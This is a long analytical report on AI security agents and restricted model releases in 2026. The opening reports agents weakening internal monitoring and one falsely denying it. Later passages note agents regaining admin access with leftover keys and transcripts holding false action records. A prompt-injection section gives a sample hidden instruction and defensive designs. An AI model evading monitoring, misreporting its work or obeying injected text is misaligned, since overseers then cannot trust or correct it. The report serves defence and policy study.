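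OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for either case. The agents may have followed their instructions too eagerly, or they may have had a tendency to avoid monitoring. The false denial is harder to explain as eagerness, though the agent could have misreported its work by mistake. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company doesn't consider these its most severe incidents. The incidents matter for defensive fleets because security agents often need access to alerts and logs, and an agent with permission to change them can disable a safeguard even by mistake.

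### Hijacking through hostile text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it studies as text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the material, a technique called prompt injection. For example, the attacker might write in a source code comment that the security team has already approved the next function and that reviewers should skip it. An agent might obey the comment, even though a person would be suspicious of it.

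Security agents are especially exposed to hijacking because their work requires them to read malware, attackers' files and bug reports from strangers. What a hijacker can gain depends on the agent's job and permissions. A hijacked search agent might overlook a flaw, and a triage agent might dismiss a genuine report. An agent that repairs code could add a new flaw, and one that holds passwords could send them to the attacker.

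The July message board shows how easily text from an unverified source can redirect agents. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. That proportion doesn't measure how often hijacking works, because the messages came from agents with the same goal and usually the same model. A stranger's instructions might be much less persuasive. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to better resist messages from unverified channels.

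Running a search several times makes it harder for an attacker who hijacks agents to hide a flaw, but easier to steal a password. Suppose a hidden instruction fools an agent in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent. The attacker has to fool every run that would otherwise have found the flaw to keep it hidden, but needs to fool only one run to get a password. The chance of fooling at least one of ten runs is about 65%. Runs of the same model aren't fully independent, so repetition protects less well against an attacker hiding a flaw than this example suggests.

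The checks that fleets already use catch some hijacking. If an injected instruction makes an agent report an imaginary flaw, a later agent or a consultant will probably fail to reproduce it. But these checks start from reported flaws, so nobody rechecks a file that the first agent wrongly called safe. Using a different model to recheck a small random sample of the files called safe would help catch these errors.

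Operators can also split reading and acting between two agents. The first reads the hostile material without access to passwords or the internet and passes on only a short form with fixed fields, such as the file, the line and the type of flaw. The second, which never sees the original text, decides what to do. The hijacker can still falsify the form, but has much less room to give the second agent instructions. However, the form leaves out details that the second agent may need to write a good repair.

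### Stolen lists of unpatched flaws

Someone who steals a list of confirmed flaws does not have to find or triage them. Many entries also include an input that triggers the flaw, which gives the thief a start on an exploit. Attackers normally discover flaws one at a time, but a stolen list could give them thousands of unpatched flaws on the same day.

Such stores are already large. In November, Anthropic had about 4,100 flaws that its outside reviewers had confirmed but it had not reported, some of which other people had already found. It also had thousands of reported flaws that still had no patch. The reviewing firms have copies of individual findings too, as do maintainers in their inboxes. A thief could get some of these findings by breaking into only the least secure of these places.

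The July incident shows how useful one agent's findings can be to another. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. The later agents used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server without repeating the original attack.

The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger reduce one part of this risk, because they record a finding without revealing it. The text behind each hash should include some random characters, or an attacker could guess a short description, compute its hash and look for a match. A hash can't be turned back into a report, so the developer still has to keep the details in a private store until the maintainers have received them, and that store remains a target.

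The developer's store of findings shrinks if it keeps each one for less time. If 20 findings arrive each day, the store holds 1,800 when each is kept for 90 days and 280 when each is kept for 14. The developer could delete the triggering input and technical details once the maintainers confirm receipt, and keep only the hash, but it would then have to reproduce the flaw if the maintainers had a question or lost the report. Deleting findings that still await review would waste the search that produced them. Reporting them faster would empty the store sooner but give overworked maintainers more to handle.

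### What safeguards cost in speed

After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia's cyber security agency advised organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and give them more autonomy only as confidence grows (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It also recommended narrow permissions, isolation and human approval for sensitive actions, all of which slow a fleet down.

| Safeguard | Harm it limits | Cost in speed |
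|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A hijacked or overreaching agent can do less | Work stops when an agent needs access that nobody foresaw |
| Separate environments | One compromised agent can't reach the others or live systems | Each task needs its own set-up, and agents can't share discoveries |
| Human approval for changes | A bad change doesn't reach live systems unseen | Changes wait for a reviewer |
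| Stopping work after an alert | An attack has less time to spread | False alarms interrupt legitimate work |

A search agent needs to read code but usually doesn't need to change it, and only the agent that submits a repair needs access to the project. Narrow permissions cause few problems when the work is predictable, but they can cause trouble when a task needs something the agent can't reach. OpenAI's agents first probed the package server in May because they couldn't access files their tasks required. Operators should check that an agent can finish its task with the access it has.

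The agents in July were supposed to be separate, but they shared a package server. Separating agents requires removing or tightly restricting such shared services, as OpenAI has now done, but this loses some of the benefits of cooperation, such as those Anthropic saw when its agents shared a forum. A compromise is to let agents share findings through a channel that the operators control and monitor.

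**Human approval.** Suppose 1,000 agents each propose five actions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 417 hours a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. If only the 2% of actions that change live systems need approval, one person can check them in a little over eight hours. This works only if the agents' permissions prevent them from changing a live system without approval.

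A second model can review actions much faster than a person. OpenAI tested such a reviewer on runs from the Hugging Face attack, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Wijk and colleagues had less encouraging results. The agent that analysed one transcript failed to make clear that an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Model reviewers can therefore reduce the number of actions that people check, but they shouldn't make the final decision on the most dangerous ones.

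OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after it had seen the attack.

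Alerts also depend on accurate records. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records of what an agent had done, apparently all from small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, though it may have been describing different runs. Keeping logs where agents can't alter them should cause little slowdown.

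Waiting for approval is most harmful when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and may add no exposure if nobody else knows about it.

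## Restricting access: staged, tiered and withheld releases

Permissions and approvals limit what an agent can do with a model, but a developer can also limit who gets the model. In a staged release, the developer delays access for some users or to some capabilities. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version in February, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

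OpenAI could not take any of those versions back, because anyone who had downloaded one could keep it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it only through an interface the developers control. The developer can then block some uses, monitor the others and withdraw access later. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up schemes of this kind in 2026 for models with strong security skills, but they started from different ideas about who should get access.

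### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. This was a withheld release, meaning one with no date set for public access. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

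Anthropic said that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models, perhaps without a commitment to deploy them safely. On this reasoning, withholding the model could only delay the danger, and the partners had to repair software in the meantime. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous requests. It planned to try new ones on a weaker model first, where a failure would do less harm.

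Partners could use the model only for defence, on their own code and on open-source software. They agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 27 million tokens that Anthropic's cooperating agents used to find 266 flaws would cost at most about $3,400. The credits could therefore pay for a great deal of searching, while the $4 million Anthropic donated to open-source organisations had to cover much of the repair work.

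On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, who brought the total to about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

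Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* calls the project "very much a PR play" and complains that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. A company gains attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell, which is a reason to discount its own description of the danger. But Mozilla and other outside maintainers confirmed and fixed flaws the model had found, so the evidence of its skill doesn't come only from Anthropic. It is harder to establish whether the model was far enough ahead of others for withholding it to make a difference.

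### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Glasswing. Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so the pilot checks users' identities and relaxes safeguards for those who are verified (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced tiers that required more checks for more permissive access. Users in the highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI at first limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

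In May, the same structure had three levels: the standard GPT-5.5, a version for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive. The standard version refused to write an exploit for a published React flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live website, and GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do that. Verified defenders using the middle level still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

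OpenAI said that it meant the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that an updated version later scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was therefore mostly restricting permission to use skills that its public model already had, whereas Anthropic was restricting access to the model itself.

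| | Project Glasswing, spring 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic selects organisations by the importance of their software | OpenAI sets criteria, and applicants prove who they are |
| How many get in | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| What they unlock | A model that the public can't use at all | Fewer refusals, and at the top a specially trained version |
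| What the developer watches | All traffic, which it keeps for 30 days (from June) | Signs of misuse, with possible limits for customers whose data it doesn't keep |

Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's criteria make access to its lower tiers less dependent on the company's judgement, but OpenAI still chose who received GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

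Admitting more people also gives attackers more ways to get access. Suppose one approved account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker or is stolen by one. The chance of at least one such account is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. The real difference between the two programmes was smaller, because one Glasswing partner could have many employees using the model. An attacker would also gain less from a typical OpenAI account, which still had some safeguards. From June, OpenAI required users of its most permissive models to log in with a method that resists phishing, because an identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account.

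### One model in two versions

Until 9 June, Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to its best model. That day, it released Fable 5 to everyone but limited some of the model's capabilities, using classifiers that send most security requests to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without those security safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

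Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its security safeguards on. In Anthropic's tests, the security safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on exploitation and hacking tasks, but the tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers.

A week earlier, the company had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release of a model with such skills. Fable 5's safeguards gave up much of the precision, blocking many harmless security requests so that people could use the model for everything else.

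The two-version design exposed the underlying model to public jailbreak attempts, a risk that withholding Mythos Preview avoided because nobody outside the programme could send it requests. Anyone could send requests to the underlying model through Fable 5, and only the safeguards kept attackers from using its full abilities.

### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

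The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Early access lets agencies test the model and repair their own systems, but it can delay other defenders' access by up to a month.

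The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its jobs include coordinating searches for flaws, confirming the findings and prioritizing patches. If it works, it could reduce the duplicate reports that take up much of maintainers' time. Other provisions direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

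The section on model releases does not authorise a mandatory licence or government clearance. That wording did not change other laws, including export controls. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary scheme, and Fable 5 was released before the scheme existed.

### The June suspension

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that Anthropic's models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

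At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required the company to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone the same day.

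Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what had happened. Officials said Anthropic had known that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. They also accused it of failing to honour the new executive order, although the voluntary scheme was still being designed. Relations were already strained because, according to the White House, Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened.

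Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and it told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model under the standard applied to Fable 5, because every safeguard in use has some narrow jailbreak.

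The public evidence on the technical dispute favours Anthropic, because much weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

But a minor bypass could still have been a reasonable cause for concern if it made a serious one seem more likely. One official said the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had made the same argument for buying time when it withheld Mythos Preview, but it had given defenders access to that model, whereas the suspension cut off defenders along with everyone else.

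Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with the public. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA did too, although the agency may have kept some access to earlier versions. According to an official quoted by a journalist, NSA teams had permission through Glasswing to use Mythos and had used it to test the security of the agency's internal networks. TechSpot reports that the suspension also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute's access while it was evaluating the models.

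Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos had organised. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes what appears to be the same letter, in which executives wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Some of them worried that if a model that finds flaws can get its developer punished, developers may eventually remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers keep theirs.

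The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, although it also caused more false alarms for programmers. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

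The suspension confirmed that keeping a model on the developer's servers lets the developer withdraw it quickly. Anthropic cut off hundreds of millions of people within hours. But it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so an order aimed at foreigners also shut out American hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies.

### The government's role since then

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for tests, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also agreed to take part in the clearinghouse. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong.

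In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The executive order created no power to approve models, but after June a developer had good reason to seek the government's agreement before a release, even if the scheme was voluntary.

OpenAI also works with governments. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute for evaluation, according to its spring announcement. By the summer, it had partnerships with EU institutions and seven other countries, including Japan and Australia. In early August, it delayed its Astra model because safety tests showed it had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

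### The schemes in December 2026

By December, the two companies' schemes looked much more alike. Anthropic still offered one model in two versions, by then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In October, it had opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers, with Glasswing members moving into the highest. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red.

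| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Confirming flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised penetration tests |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
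| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vetted organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and, with separate approval, GPT-6 Cyber |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera can therefore apply for a version of the model class that Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations in April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a two-day target for Defense Access decisions. OpenAI, by contrast, has tightened access at the top of its scheme. An organisation with Red access still needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and can connect only from approved network addresses.

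Higher tiers require better evidence. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show proof of recent work. The organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, which provides the most permissive version. Even at this tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

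OpenAI requires individuals to register at least one physical security key with their account. It had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. Such checks reduce the number of attackers who gain access, but a forged document, a corrupt employee or a software fault can still let one through.

Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers of Claude Security have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive findings and suggested patches, but they can't ask Mythos for anything else. Security companies are building similar products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from people who can steer the model directly. A customer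 who receives only a patch can't tell the model to write ransomware. But attackers can also use a list of flaws. Unless the provider checks who owns the code, someone could submit a copy of a popular open-source library and learn how to attack its users.

### Whether restriction prevented attacks

There is no public record of an attack that failed because the attacker couldn't get Mythos, so the available evidence is less direct. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards kept it from making progress on hacking tasks, so restrictions do withhold a useful ability from people who don't try to get around them. Mythos-class models appear rarely in Anthropic's latest misuse report, which is consistent with this but has other possible explanations.

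When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Here too, it is unclear whether the staged release had given people time to prepare or the model had never been as dangerous as OpenAI feared.

The effect of restricting Mythos Preview is hard to measure, partly because it was the only model of its kind for such a short time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that tests found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so attackers did not simply get an unrestricted substitute. Still, a comparison of attacks before and after April would reflect several changes besides the restriction. Glasswing partners were also repairing software throughout, so a fall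 in attacks on that software could be due to the repairs, the restriction or both.

The June suspension is a weak natural experiment, even though nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. It removed the models from attackers and defenders together, after only three days of public access. It was also too short. CISA's catalogue has grown by about one exploited flaw a day in 2026, so we would expect about 19 additions in the 19 days before Fable 5 returned. Chance alone would move that number by four or five, enough to hide a fall of a fifth. Many of the additions would also concern attacks that had started before the suspension.

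Attackers' own records could be more informative. Logs from servers like the one that held exploit_agent could show which requests commercial models refused, whether the attackers then succeeded with another model, and how long the switch took. A refusal followed by a successful attack an hour later would suggest that the restriction had achieved little. Logs of attackers repeatedly failing and giving up on a target would be the closest thing yet to direct evidence that restricting a model had prevented an attack.

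## How long restrictions hold and whom they exclude

A restriction delays attackers only until they get a similar model some other way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several routes, including theft, leaks, resold access and rival releases. The developer keeps more control with some routes than with others.

| Route | What the attacker gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
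| Shared, stolen or resold login | The restricted model, on the developer's servers | Watch for misuse and close the account |
| Theft of the model's parameters | The restricted model, on the attacker's own computers | Nothing, once a copy exists |
| Distillation, or training another model on the restricted model's answers | An imitation that may lack some skills | Block accounts that collect answers in bulk |
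| A rival's hosted model | Similar skills behind the rival's safeguards | Nothing, though the rival can monitor users |
| An open-weight model | Similar skills with no monitoring | Nothing |

Attackers need only one of these routes. If each had an independent 10% chance of opening within six months, the chance of at least one opening would be about 41%.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distillation, saying it trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Distillation may pass on less hacking skill than coding skill, because Fable's classifiers block most security answers, leaving few to copy. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at hacking, but open-weight models usually lag, so this doesn't confirm the accusation.

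### The Mythos Preview leak

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was located online. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group used the model through a login, and the reports don't suggest that anyone copied its parameters.

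Bloomberg's report that outsiders gained access to the model relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter, and was supported by screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went further. The evidence of access is fairly strong, but the claim that the outsiders never used the model for hacking is less well supported because it comes from the same anonymous person.

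The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Misuse monitoring may have had little to detect if the group really avoided security work, but checks on who was using the model should have caught the group sooner.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. The leak doesn't show that, but if a chat group could get access, a state's hackers might too. The group got in through a supplier, so more people can be in a position to leak a model than a short list of approved partners suggests.

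### The head start in months

The head start is the time between defenders' first use of a restricted model and attackers' first use of an equivalent. If a rival's hosted model counts, GPT-5.5 ended Mythos Preview's head start after about 16 days. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An equivalent open-weight model ends the head start more completely because it has no lasting safeguards.

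The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this longer gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break through step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude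 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models. The four-to-seven-month estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

Later tests covered two Moonshot models. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Martin (2026) reports AISI's December results for that model in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

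| Open-weight model | Test | Its result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Full code execution on none | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 on average, finished once in 10 attempts | Step 28.5 on average for the strongest US models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life, a small corporate network | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 |
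| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A harder version of Doing Life | Finished once | Mythos 5 came close |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | Never finished | Mythos 5 never finished, but two GPT-6 models did |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the exploit test, which gives partial credit, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. Less than five months later, AISI judged Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap, measured in months, has "broadly held", while the level of skill anyone can download has risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

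Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equally good. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time. Either Mythos 5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro could be clearly better than the other without the difference showing up in these tests.

If Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly equal to Mythos 5, Mythos 5 had a lead of just under five months, from 9 June until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in early November. The first Glasswing partners, who received Mythos Preview in April, had a head start of at most about seven months. By the time of Moonshot's release, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and nobody knows how many of the rest Kimi K3.1 Pro could find.

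### Why equal scores can hide unequal danger

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company. No staff watch the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In The Last Ones, the designers also built in a path to the goal and placed the attacker inside the network at the start. The newer ranges have stronger security, but AISI cautions that success there doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. If two models each finished in three of ten attempts, but one set off five alarms and the other 500, only the first would be much use against a company that responds to alarms.

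Scores also depend on how much computing each model may use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI has warned against judging a model's danger from tests that allow little computing. Each attempt at The Last Ones stops at 100 million tokens. With a higher limit, one model might get further while another with the same score did not.

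Attackers care about price too. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus attempt cost as much as 71 DeepSeek attempts. The cheaper model could be more useful against thousands of neglected servers, though 71 clumsy attempts on a single guarded target might only alert its defenders. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that attackers can profit from agents that usually fail if each attempt costs very little.

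Open-weight models are more useful to attackers than US models with equal scores, because a real attacker would have to get past the US models' safeguards. In the July tests, the evaluators switched those safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, even though AISI had not modified it, and each successful attack cost about $42.

Hardware requirements make large open-weight models somewhat less useful to attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many attackers would have to rent such a system, and the rental company could notice what they were doing or turn them away.

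Attackers also differ, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing them by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. For example, a ransomware gang that already knows how to collect payments needs less from a model than a novice does. The same release could make the gang much faster but leave the novice with access to a network and no way to profit from it.

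### Removing hacking skills from a downloadable model

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on monitoring, so they have to limit dangerous skills before release. Anyone who has the model's parameters can often easily undo its refusal training. Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeping the model from learning some of the skills.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model had grown steadily better at hacking during training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

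Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks, the smallest number that fits all four percentages.

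| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

At face value, the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. If the test had only 21 tasks, the removal added two failures, which could easily be chance. The scores would also fit a larger test whose task count is a multiple of 21, and the same difference would then be less likely to be chance.

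The result supports the argument Zhuo and colleagues made in February that filtering data can't remove most hacking ability, because that ability comes from general skill at reasoning and writing code. An agent can also look up missing facts while it works. Moonshot's model seems to have learned most of what it needed to write exploits from ordinary coding practice.

The experiment doesn't rule out that a more thorough removal could work. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it may have kept security knowledge from earlier training. Filtering out security material from the start of training might work better, but it might also make the model worse at writing secure code. Anyone who downloads the model could still train it on security material. That takes more effort than rewording a request, so removal may stop casual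 users more often than organised groups.

### Defenders without access

Published figures show roughly how many defenders the developers admitted, but little about who they were. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, so most of the nearly 200 countries probably had no member. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it turned down, or which countries and sectors they came from. Those figures would still leave out defenders who never applied because they expected a refusal or didn't know the scheme existed.

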